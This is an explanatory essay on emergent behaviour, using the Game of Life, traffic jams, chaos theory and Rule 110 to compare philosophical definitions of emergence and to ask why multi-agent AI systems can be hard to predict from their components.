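# Emergent behaviour in complex systems and in agentic AI

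## What emergence is, shown on a simple system

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that no component shows on its own and that arises from the components' interactions. Common examples are flocks of birds, termite colonies and traffic jams. A component is any of the interacting units, such as a bird, a molecule or a program. A complex system is one with many components whose interactions, often with feedback, shape what the whole does. Philosophers have discussed emergence since the 1840s, and physicists began to study it seriously in the 1970s. It now also concerns people who try to secure groups of AI programs.

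Most of the vocabulary is easier to learn on a system small enough to work through with a pencil.

### The Game of Life

The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970) presented it to readers of *Scientific American* in *The Game of Life, Part I*. A person only chooses the starting pattern, and the rules determine every later one.

The board is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time passes in steps, called ticks or generations, and at each tick three rules apply to all cells at once:

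- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. Any other dead cell stays dead.

The cells are the components here. Components interact when the state of one affects what another does next, and in Life this happens only through the count of live neighbours. A cell affects its neighbours at the next tick, and they affect it at the tick after that. Feedback is this process, in which the effects of a cell's state return to the same cell. The rules are also non-linear, meaning that effects do not grow in proportion to their causes. For example, a dead cell stays dead with two live neighbours, comes to life with three, and stays dead with four.

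The microstate of a system is the full description of every component, which for Life is the list of all live cells. A macrostate is a coarser description of the whole, such as "five live cells". Many microstates fit one macrostate. For example, five live cells can be arranged in 53,130 ways on a five-by-five patch of the board.

One of those ways is the glider. Here it is at the start and after each of the next four ticks, with live cells as # and dead cells as dots:

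```
start     1         2         3         4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At the first tick, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the row of three die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead cell under the middle of that row and the dead cell at the left end of the second row come alive because each has exactly three. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two cells also die and two come alive at every later tick. After the fourth tick, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right, and on an otherwise empty board the cycle repeats forever.

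Cells cannot move, and no cell that was live at the start stays live through all four ticks. The rules contain no term for a glider, a direction or movement. Still, "the glider travels one cell diagonally every four ticks" is a true and useful statement about the board. It lets us predict that after 4,000 ticks the glider will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 across, without working out the state of any cell at the ticks in between.

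Conway did not design the glider, and its discovery surprised his own group. He had chosen his rules after long experiment to make the behaviour "both interesting and unpredictable", in Gardner's words. Gardner credited the discovery to Conway, but according to the *Glider* entry in LifeWiki, an encyclopedia of the game, the mathematician Richard Guy made it in late 1969. Guy was keeping track of debris while the group followed another pattern by hand, and at generation 69 he called the others over to see "a piece that's walking".

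The pattern they were following was the R-pentomino, which also has five cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The R-pentomino takes 1,103 generations to settle. Every other connected shape of fewer than six cells settles within ten, according to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*. Its population rises and falls with no obvious pattern. In the counts from *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life* (Alcover, 2016), it grows from 5 to 18 in eight generations, drops to 11 at the ninth, reaches 80 at generation 62 and is down to 52 by generation 69. When Gardner first wrote about it, Conway had tracked it for 460 generations and no one knew how it would end. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan of Case Western Reserve University were the first to follow it to the end, when 116 live cells remain, including six gliders moving outward. The pattern is then settled as Runestone Academy's *Conway's Conjecture*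 defines the term, because everything left on the board is unchanging, repeats in place, or is a glider that will never hit anything.

The early part of this history shows non-linearity at a larger scale than a single cell. According to LifeWiki, much of the activity has shrunk to two halves by generation 40. If each half were alone on a board, one would turn into four blinkers (rows of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical) and the other into four beehives (six-cell shapes that never change). Together, the halves react and produce a large cloud of new growth, rather than the 36 live cells in these settled patterns that adding their separate futures would predict. Adding does work for a fragment that breaks away around generation 27. Once it has left a small block behind, it no longer touches the rest, and deleting it doesn't change what the rest does.

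The macrostate "five live cells" is almost useless for predicting the future, because it fits both the glider and the R-pentomino. The description "one glider, alone, heading down and right" is enough to predict the future completely. The people who studied the R-pentomino had to run the rules to see what it would do. Whether a cleverer method could always replace running the rules is a separate question, and it leads to undecidable problems, which no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

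### Resultant and emergent properties

A pile of sand can weigh two kilograms although no grain in it does. The survey article *Emergence* uses this case to argue that meeting the first half of the definition above, that the whole has something its components lack, is not enough for emergence. The pile's weight is the sum of the grains' weights. Shovelling the sand into another shape doesn't change that sum, because each grain contributes the same weight regardless of the others. Such a property is called a resultant. The second half of the definition excludes resultants by requiring that the behaviour arise from interaction.

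A traffic jam passes the test for emergence. Suppose each car in a single-lane jam takes up eight metres of road, and one car drives off from the front every two seconds. The front of the jam then moves backwards by eight metres every two seconds, or about 14 kilometres an hour. If new cars arrive at the back at the same rate, the jam keeps its length and travels backwards at that speed, although every car in it is either stopped or moving forwards. After a few minutes it consists of entirely different cars. The jam's motion comes from how each driver reacts to the car ahead. Adding up the cars' speeds, however exactly they are measured, can't produce this backward motion, because no car has a negative speed.

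The philosopher John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). His first example came from mechanics. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, a principle Mill called the Composition of Causes. Chemistry was his counterexample, since water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill also saw that where the principle fails, effects need not be proportional to their causes. Some heat makes a body swell, twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may decompose it, and no ratio holds between effects so different in kind.

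The terms "resultant" and "emergent" come from George Henry Lewes's *Resultants and Emergents*, a passage in his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). A resultant is a sum or difference of the forces at work, each of which can be traced in it. An emergent arises from the combined agents "in a form which does not display the agents in action". The biologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan later illustrated both with one example in *Emergence* (1921). When carbon and sulphur combine, anyone can predict the compound's weight, but Morgan claimed that nobody could predict various other properties before seeing an instance of it.

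These passages make two separate claims about an emergent effect, that it is not a sum and that nobody can predict it. The first can hold without the second, since the glider is not a sum of what single cells do, but a child who knows the three rules can derive it in a few minutes. Whether water counts as unpredictable has changed over time. Lewes expected that a formula might some day express how it forms, and said that "till then" it must count as an emergent. *Emergence* recounts that quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonds in the late 1920s, and that claims of emergence in chemistry then lost support. The properties of water can still be called emergent in the sense of "not a sum", but anyone who means "unpredictable" has to say for whom, and with what knowledge. Later authors specified this. In 1925, C. D. Broad required that the behaviour be impossible to deduce even in principle,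 while Mark Bedau's "weak" emergence requires only that one must simulate the system to derive it.

### Anderson: reducing a system is not rebuilding it

The best-known statement of the idea of emergence from within physics is Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter, including brains, obeys one set of simple laws, and that physicists know those laws fairly well. But he rejected the inference, drawn by many of his colleagues, that only people who study those laws do fundamental work and everyone else applies the results. That inference also requires what he called the constructionist hypothesis, which says that someone who has the laws can start from them and reconstruct the universe. He held that this hypothesis fails when systems become large and complex.

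He makes his argument with a series of molecules of growing size. Ammonia has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms, and chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. That pyramid and its upside-down twin are equivalent under the laws of quantum mechanics, and the real molecule doesn't stay in either shape. It flips between them as the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and back, some thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier again, nobody had observed the flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it must still happen. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms cannot reasonably be expected to flip. The sugar that living things make is always twisted in the same direction, and it stays that way. In a large crystal, the corresponding reversal would not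 happen by itself within the age of the universe.

The same symmetric laws apply throughout this series, but the structure that a scientist has to describe changes with the number of particles. The state of a large system usually has less symmetry than the laws that govern it, which physicists call broken symmetry. The laws allow the lopsided structure, but it is not obvious from them. Anderson challenged his readers to predict the behaviour of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first assuming the pyramid shape used by chemists. He therefore held that each science, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology, needs its own concepts, and that these take as much invention as the concepts of the science below it.

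Anderson's historical evidence is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperature. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did. This delay is good evidence that construction is hard, but weaker evidence for any stronger claim, because the eventual explanation used only the known laws. Anderson's wording is mostly careful on this point. He expected synthesis to be "all but impossible", but thought that analysis, which works down from a known phenomenon to the laws behind it, was often possible and fruitful.

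Life partly fits the claim, because its three rules are the complete physics of the board, yet Conway's group discovered the glider by seeing one. The fit is imperfect because a computer can reproduce everything that happens on a Life board by running the rules, which nobody can do for a crystal atom by atom. But the run produces only a long list of live and dead cells, and somebody still has to recognise five of them as a pattern worth naming.

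### AI agents as components

The components of a complex system can also be software, such as AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and chooses again. An agent repairing a program might open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the error message, and edit the file again.

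A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another, whether or not anyone designed it that way. A company may set up ten agents to exchange messages, but two agents from different companies also form such a system if one writes to a web page that the other reads. The terms from the Life board also apply here. Messages and shared files are the interactions, and there is feedback when what one agent writes shapes another agent's reply and that reply comes back to the first. The microstate includes the contents of every agent's working memory and files, and "the repair is finished" is a macrostate.

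People who secure software usually begin with a threat model, a structured account of what they are protecting, what can go wrong, and what they will do about it. To work out what can go wrong, they need some idea of what the system might do. For a multi-agent system, they may not be able to get this from descriptions of the individual agents.

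## Weak, strong and other definitions of emergence

Philosophers have based definitions of emergence on three senses in which a system's behaviour can be unpredictable from its components. The behaviour may be impossible to deduce, deducing it may take as much work as running the system, or it may only surprise the observer. Other definitions don't involve prediction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes a general notion of emergence in which the whole depends on its components but is also in some way autonomous from them. Most of the disagreement is about what this autonomy consists of.

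### Strong emergence

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, asks how far the differences between material things, such as living and lifeless ones or oxygen and silver, are irreducible. He calls the behaviour of a whole emergent if no one could deduce it even from complete knowledge of how its components behave alone and in other combinations. Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, attributes the same criterion to several other writers of the 1920s.

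The words "in other combinations" make the test hard to pass. Someone who has never seen hydrogen or oxygen react might fail to predict the properties of water for that reason alone, so Broad lets them study every other compound of the two first. If they still can't deduce the properties of water, they can learn them only by studying water itself.

In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad contrasted emergence with what he called Mechanism. In the extreme form he describes, there is only one kind of material, and each particle obeys one elementary law, however complex the collection it belongs to. Conway's Game of Life is a mechanism in this sense because the same three rules apply to a cell in a glider and to a cell in a heap of debris, so nothing that happens on the board is emergent by Broad's test.

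In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) warned that "emergence" expresses two quite different concepts, which he labelled strong and weak. In 2006 he defined a high-level phenomenon as strongly emergent if it arises from a low-level domain but truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths in that domain (quoted in the Physics Forums thread *Weak and Strong Emergence, what is it?*). Such a phenomenon would be unpredictable even to a reasoner with complete information and unlimited time.

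Broad's test and Chalmers's can give different results. Suppose that atoms in water obeyed a special law that held nowhere else. Water would pass Broad's test, because no study of other compounds would reveal the law. It might fail Chalmers's, because the low-level truths include what the atoms in water do, and someone who knew all of those truths could perhaps deduce how water behaves. Consciousness is a better candidate for Chalmers's sense, since it isn't obvious that someone with a complete record of every particle in a brain could deduce whether its owner feels anything.

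A third version defines strong emergence by what the whole can cause. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) takes this version from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor. An emergent property in this sense depends on the properties of the parts, but no part has it. It is also more than the parts' arrangement, and it directly influences what the parts do. Philosophers call this influence of a whole on its parts downward causation.

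### The case against downward causation, and a reply

*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) sets out the best-known objections to downward causation, which come from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that a decision is an emergent property of a brain and that it makes a particular neuron fire. Earlier events among the brain's molecules presumably suffice to make that neuron fire, in which case the decision is redundant as a cause. If the molecules would not have made the neuron fire, then the decision has overridden the physical laws that govern them. Emergentists seem to have to accept one of these two conclusions.

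Kim also worried about circularity. The molecules wholly produce the decision, so it is hard to see how the decision could alter them.

Bedau found strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic". By definition, the new causal power can't come from combining the powers of the parts, so nobody can say where it comes from. He also complained that the idea had no scientific use. In 1997 he noted that recent defenders all cited the same papers, generally about 25 years old, by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, on embryonic cells and on consciousness.

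An emergentist can answer Kim by rejecting his assumption that earlier molecular events, under the laws of molecules, always suffice for what happens next. This assumption is close to Broad's Mechanism, which emergentists deny. If additional laws apply inside certain wholes, a molecule in a conscious brain can behave unusually without breaking any law, because the laws found by studying simpler systems were incomplete. According to the Physics Forums thread, Chalmers also suggests that higher-level laws exist.

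This reply makes strong emergence a claim about physics that evidence could support. Bedau accepts this and says he would embrace strong emergence if the evidence were compelling. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* reports that Brian McLaughlin, a historian of emergentism, judged Broad's theory coherent but without empirical support. The paper is inclined to agree that the theory is coherent, but doubts that Broad or McLaughlin showed it to be a real possibility. The debate continues largely because no one has yet explained consciousness in terms of the brain's parts. Bedau leaves open whether that reflects strong emergence or just our ignorance.

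### Weak emergence

Under Bedau's own 1997 definition, a macrostate is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the components and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules to the components step by step. In a closed, deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state. In an open system, the external conditions also include everything that enters or leaves. If the rules involve chance, the external conditions also include every chance outcome.

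Bedau's main example is the R-pentomino, a pattern in the Game of Life. Some Life patterns grow forever, such as a glider gun, which sends out a new glider at regular intervals. The R-pentomino also sends out gliders, but it eventually stops growing. Apart from the escaping gliders, the final pattern fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out was to run the rules until the pattern settled, so Bedau counts the limit on its growth as weakly emergent.

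His 2002 paper describes a contrasting case, a game called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has any live neighbour, and live cells never die. A single live cell becomes a square that grows by one cell on every side at each tick. After *n* ticks it has (2*n* + 1)² live cells, so after 1,000 ticks it has 4,004,001. The size of the square is not weakly emergent, because the formula gives it without a simulation.

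Bedau calls a weakly emergent macrostate "unpredictable" in the sense that the only way to predict it is to work through every step. Anyone with the rules and the external conditions can do this and be certain of the result, though he concedes that some philosophers would not call it a prediction. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps, so the limitation is not a human one. The 2002 paper therefore equates weak emergence with computational irreducibility, which means that no method gives a system's later state with substantially less work than running the system.

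Bedau admitted that he had no proof that the R-pentomino lacks a shortcut. His claim rests on experience with many patterns. If someone found a shortcut, it would show that the limit on the R-pentomino's growth was never weakly emergent.

The 2002 paper also places weak emergence between strong emergence and the broader category Bedau calls nominal emergence. A property is nominally emergent if wholes can have it but their components can't. A circle's shape is an example, since the circle consists of points and a single point has no shape. But the shape is still a resultant, because it follows immediately from the fact that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre. A weakly emergent property must be nominally emergent and also derivable only by simulation.

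Wholes can affect their parts in this account too, but harmlessly. Bedau describes a glider gun that fires every 46 ticks. A particular cell in the gliders' path is live for four ticks, dead for 42, and then live again. The gun causes this rhythm only through its cells acting on their neighbours. The gun and its cells are therefore not separate causes, so Kim's choice between a redundant cause and one that violates physical laws doesn't arise. The causation isn't circular either, because the gun affects the cell at later ticks and doesn't alter the states that produced it. Similarly, an ocean wave that demolishes a sandcastle moves each grain at the top of the castle.

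### Baker's objection and Hovda's degrees

A definition that relies on "only by simulation" must distinguish simulation from other kinds of derivation. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that nobody has done this, using Bedau's own example, the R-pentomino. The board is infinite, so no one updates every cell. Instead, they reason that a dead cell surrounded by dead cells stays dead, and skip it. No finite run can establish what happens at all later ticks, so once the pattern has settled, they stop the run and reason that the remaining blocks will never change and the blinkers will flip forever. The derivation therefore mixes simulation with ordinary proof.

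Baker also points to a derivation that uses no simulation: if a pattern is an R-pentomino, its growth is bounded; this pattern is an R-pentomino; so its growth is bounded. The argument is valid but a cheat, because someone had to run the pattern to learn the first premise. One could require people to be justified in believing their premises without a simulation. But requiring modellers to be justified in believing their assumptions would disqualify many good simulations, since modellers often start from simplifying assumptions they know to be false.

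A defender of Bedau can say that the run was still indispensable to the derivation. Paul Hovda went further and proposed that emergence comes in degrees, with a fact being more emergent the more simulation one needs to derive it. Deriving the glider's position after 4,000 ticks requires only four ticks of simulation, because the cycle then repeats. Deriving the fate of the R-pentomino requires 1,103 ticks, unless someone finds a shortcut.

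Hovda's proposal handles mixed derivations well because it is based on how much of the work is simulation rather than on whether all of it is. Its drawback is that the amount of simulation needed depends on the formal system used to write the derivation, and Hovda leaves open how deep this dependence goes. Bedau had already accepted in 2002 that weak emergence forms a spectrum.

### Is weak emergence in the world or in our knowledge?

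The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that Bedau's definition describes only a limit on what people can know. Berenstain explains in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that Wilson objects because the definition allows the whole to be nothing over and above its parts. If a glider is just cells, the difficulty of deriving its behaviour adds nothing to the world.

Bedau answers that what matters is whether a shortcut exists, not whether anyone has found it. Baker criticises the definition but supports Bedau on this point with an analogy. Mathematicians define irrational numbers as those that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, yet whether a number is irrational doesn't depend on anyone's abilities. The analogy shows that weak emergence can be objective, but it doesn't fully answer Wilson, because there can be an objective fact about which derivations exist even if the whole is nothing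 more than its parts.

Bedau also argues that some emergent regularities belong to the world and not just to our descriptions. Suppose that a transit strike puts so many extra cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. The history of each car explains the delay, but it leaves out that everyone would still have been late if entirely different cars had been on the road. They would have been late because traffic density passed a critical level. Bedau makes the same argument about glider guns, which differ from debris that happens to emit six gliders in a row. Baker finds the glider example circular, because Bedau's claim is that an altered gun would still emit gliders if it were still a gun. The traffic example seems stronger, since one can measure density without knowing whether anyone was late.

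Berenstain thinks the definition is too broad. An arrangement of live and dead cells that looks like pure noise may also be derivable only by simulation, yet it hardly seems worth calling emergent. She therefore adds the requirement that the macrostate be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing every cell. This excludes the noise while still counting the patterns as emergent.

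This dispute matters less for predicting what a system will do than its length suggests. Wilson's objection is about what weak emergence adds to the world, and it doesn't make it any easier to find a shortcut to predicting the system's behaviour.

### Definitions that don't depend on prediction

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, often the system's components. Novel behaviour has features that the comparison class lacks, or that can't be defined in terms of that class. Robust behaviour stays the same under various assumptions about the class. A traffic jam is novel because it moves backwards though no car does, and robust because it moves this way whichever cars are in it.

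On this definition, emergence is compatible with reduction, by which Butterfield means deducing one theory from another using suitable definitions. He argues that a deduction can yield something novel when some quantity grows without limit. In geometry, for example, every regular polygon has corners, but as the number of sides grows without limit the polygon approaches a circle, which has none, and the proof is easy to follow. Butterfield rejects downward causation but accepts Bedau's weak emergence as one of several legitimate senses of the word. He concedes that his own definition leaves room for judgement, because people may disagree about which comparison class is appropriate and which features are striking.

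Ryan instead defines emergence using the scope and resolution of an observer's description. Scope is the set of components the description covers, and resolution is how fine its distinctions are. A property is emergent if it is present in a macrostate but not in the microstate, and the two may differ in scope or resolution. If they differ only in resolution, the fine description already contains everything in the coarse one, and someone who knew how to convert between them would find the property there. Ryan calls such a property weakly emergent and attributes it to a limitation of the observer, so he sides with Wilson in that dispute.

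Ryan treats a difference in scope separately, using the example of a Möbius strip, a band with a single twist that has only one side. If the strip is built from a loop of triangles, removing any triangle leaves a surface with two sides. No smaller collection of the triangles is one-sided, and examining them more closely doesn't reveal the property. Ryan therefore considers one-sidedness a genuinely novel emergent property, even though mathematicians understand it completely and don't find it surprising.

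### Surprise

One possible definition calls behaviour emergent if it surprises the people watching. Chalmers treated emergence as partly psychological in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990). His later definition of weak emergence, quoted in the blog post *Fait-divers on emergence by David Chalmers* (2025), covers truths that are "unexpected" given the low-level principles. His "weak emergence" therefore differs from Bedau's.

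Surprise alone makes a poor definition of emergence because it depends on the observer. The glider surprised Conway's group in 1969 but no longer surprises Life enthusiasts, though it hasn't changed. Under this definition, a system that runs unobserved would have no emergent behaviour. Surprise can also arise without any interaction between components, as when a typing error crashes a single program, which may astonish its user. Surprise is still useful as a sign that people's expectations were wrong, and it may prompt them to look for an interaction they had overlooked.

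### Three cases, and computer systems

The definitions sort the glider, the traffic jam and consciousness as follows:

| Definition | Glider | Traffic jam | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong emergence | No. The rules fix every step. | No sign of it. | Disputed, and the main candidate. |
| Weak emergence, with a sharp line | No. After four ticks, a formula gives its path. | Plausible for real traffic. In the idealised single-lane jam, a simple division gives the speed. | Unknown. No one has derived it, by simulation or otherwise. |
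| Weak emergence, by degrees | Very low. | Low for the idealised jam, probably higher for real traffic. | Unknown. |
| Novel and robust behaviour | Yes, on an otherwise empty board. | Yes. | Yes, if no neuron is conscious and replacing a few makes no difference. |
| Novelty through scope | Yes. No smaller part of it travels. | Yes. No single car is a jam. | Yes, if no single neuron is conscious. |
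| Surprise | In 1969, yes. | For some drivers. | Depends on the observer. |

Weak emergence, preferably treated as a matter of degree, is the sense that matters for predicting what computer systems do. A program's rules are fully specified. This is true even of a language model, because the numbers that determine its output are stored in a file, even though training rather than a programmer sets them. Anyone with the code, the starting state and every input could in principle rerun the system and get the same behaviour. Strong emergence therefore has no role in explaining why a system sent a message or deleted a file, whether or not computers could be conscious.

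In practice, nobody knows every input beforehand, because messages from outside, the timing of other programs and random choices are all external conditions in Bedau's sense. A connected system can therefore be unpredictable either because there is no shortcut for predicting it or because inputs are missing, and more computing power doesn't supply missing inputs. Ryan's account implies that testing programs one at a time will miss any behaviour that requires two, however detailed the tests are.

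## Why full knowledge of the components may not give a prediction

Full knowledge of a system's components may mean one of three things. It may mean knowing how each component behaves in isolation. It may also include knowing how the components interact, and therefore every rule of the system. Or it may include both every rule and the exact starting state.

Writers on emergence differ in how much they assume the predictor knows. Broad's test excludes knowledge of how the components interact in the whole itself. *Weak Emergence and Complexity* (Thorén and Gerlee, 2010) quotes a 1962 definition by Herbert Simon, under which a system is complex if the whole is hard to infer even "given the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction". Bedau's weak emergence also assumes knowledge of the starting state. So the claim that nobody can predict a whole from its components is incomplete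 until its author says how much the predictor knows.

Four separate obstacles can stop a prediction, and more knowledge removes only some of them.

### Missing interactions

Suppose a researcher studies the cells of the Game of Life one at a time, each on an otherwise empty board. A live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next tick, and a dead cell stays dead. She might conclude from this that every board goes blank after one tick.

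In games of this type, a cell's next state depends on whether it is live and how many of its eight neighbours are live. Two states and nine possible counts make 18 cases. Her experiments cover only the two cases in which no neighbour is live. In each of the other 16, the cell's next state could be live or dead, so 2¹⁶, or 65,536, sets of rules fit her results, and only one of them is Life. Measuring single cells more carefully would not rule out any of the others.

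One could object that this makes every property of a whole unpredictable, including its weight. Thorén and Gerlee point out that how quantities combine is an empirical matter, so people had to study combinations even to learn that weights add. Broad's test avoids the objection by allowing the study of other combinations, but Thorén and Gerlee, following McLaughlin, note that almost nothing then counts as emergent.

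Other combinations can also mislead. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) describes an example that uses a row of cells, each active or inactive, and three rules for a cell's next state:

- Rule 5: the cell is active only if both its neighbours are inactive.
- Rule 36: the cell is active only if both its neighbours are in the opposite state to its own.
- Rule 37: the same as rule 36, except that the cell is also active if it and both its neighbours are inactive.

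None of these rules distinguishes left from right, so a symmetric row governed by any one of them stays symmetric. The paper instead assigns the rules to the cells in the repeating order 36, 37, 5 and treats each block of three cells as one larger cell, with 100 standing for 0 and 000 standing for 1. Three steps of this mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly, and Rule 110 does distinguish left from right and can carry out any computation. The asymmetry comes from the order of the rules, which becomes 5, 37, 36 when read backwards. Even thorough tests of each rule in rows governed by that rule alone would not reveal it.

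This obstacle prevents prediction only when the predictor doesn't know how the components interact. Someone who knows all three rules and their order can work out what the mixture does, as the paper shows.

### Sensitive dependence on the starting state

Someone who knows every rule of a system usually still has to measure its starting state, and measurements contain errors. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz examined what this means for weather forecasting in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), using three equations he had simplified from a model of a fluid heated from below. The equations involve no chance, yet almost none of their solutions repeat.

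Lorenz's general argument concerns systems that stay within bounds and keep returning close to earlier states. If small differences stayed small, the system would follow almost the same course after each near-return, and its history would nearly repeat. In a system whose history does not nearly repeat, small differences must therefore grow. Lorenz concluded that two states differing by "imperceptible amounts" may develop into very different ones. Since every real observation contains some error, an acceptable forecast of the distant future may be impossible.

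In many such systems, a small error grows exponentially on average. An error of size δ becomes roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average growth rate. Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the horizon of useful prediction:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The logistic map is a convenient example. It is a simple population model in which *x*, a number between 0 and 1, becomes *rx*(1 − *x*) at each step. When *r* is 4, λ is ln 2, so an error doubles at each step on average. The table follows two populations that start 0.001 apart (figures rounded):

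| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

The formula predicts that the difference will reach 0.1 after 6.6 steps, and the difference passes 0.1 at step 7. It shrinks at step 3, because λ is only an average and the growth varies from step to step. The review article *Predictability* gives this variation as one reason why the formula is too naive for realistic systems. Another reason is that the formula's derivation assumes errors much smaller than the ones forecasters deal with.

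More precise measurement extends the prediction horizon only slowly. An error of 10⁻¹² has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹ to reach 0.1, which takes about 37 steps at roughly one doubling per step. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to 10⁻¹⁵, extends the horizon to about 47 steps, and another ten steps would require another thousandfold improvement.

The atmosphere can be even harder to predict. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a turbulent fluid the formula holds only for velocity errors smaller than the speed of the smallest eddies. By the paper's scaling relations, that speed is about six centimetres per second for a wind of ten metres per second and a length of one kilometre. Smaller errors grow nearly threefold every few thousandths of a second. The larger errors that matter to a forecaster grow more slowly, at the pace of larger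 eddies. Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some fluids therefore have a finite prediction horizon "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

A rough calculation shows why shrinking the initial error may extend a prediction by only a limited time. In the scaling relations that Valadão and colleagues use, halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63. Suppose an error needs one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. Confining the initial error to ever smaller eddies then adds ever shorter delays, and the total delay never exceeds about 2.7 turnovers of the largest eddy.

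Sensitive dependence prevents prediction when someone knows the components and their interactions but knows the starting state only approximately. If they know the starting state exactly, the difficulty can disappear. For the logistic map at *r* = 4, the value after *t* steps is sin²(2ᵗθ), where θ is the angle whose sine is the square root of the starting value. This formula gives the value at any step without calculating the earlier ones, although using it for step 1,000,000 requires knowing θ to about a million binary digits.

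Nobody can measure the exact starting state of the weather, but anyone with access to a digital system's memory can copy every bit of it without error. The other two obstacles to prediction remain even with such a copy.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s, and later in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut for predicting them. He based this on a broader proposal, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. A predictor would then have no computational advantage over the system itself.

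Rule 110, the rule that the mixture above reproduces, is the best-known test of this idea. It applies to an endless row of 0s and 1s. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. Here are the first eight rows from a single 1, with # for 1 and a dot for 0:

```
. . . . . . . #
. . . . . . # #
. . . . . # # #
. . . . # # . #
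. . . # # # # #
. . # # . . . #
. # # # . . # #
# # . # . # # #
```

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Its head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. Turing machines can carry out any program that runs on an ordinary computer.

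*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. The machine is first translated into a tag system, which repeatedly removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to the end. Another translation leads to a row with repeating patterns on both sides of a central pattern that holds the data. Structures like the gliders in Life travel along the row, and their collisions carry out the computation. The string 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts, meaning that it finishes and stops.

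Universality alone doesn't show that prediction takes a lot of computation. The original construction for Rule 110 seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulated, because the tag system could not keep track of the order of symbols on the tape and had to store numbers as long tallies. A shortcut for predicting Rule 110 might therefore have skipped only these extra steps. *Book Review*, a review of Wolfram's book, identified an efficient simulation as the missing step in proving that a related problem is hard, that of determining whether some starting row leads to a given later row.

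Neary and Woods (2006) showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows only as a fixed power of the number the machine takes. Predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is therefore P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If many processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than running it, they could speed up every problem in P to the same extent. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

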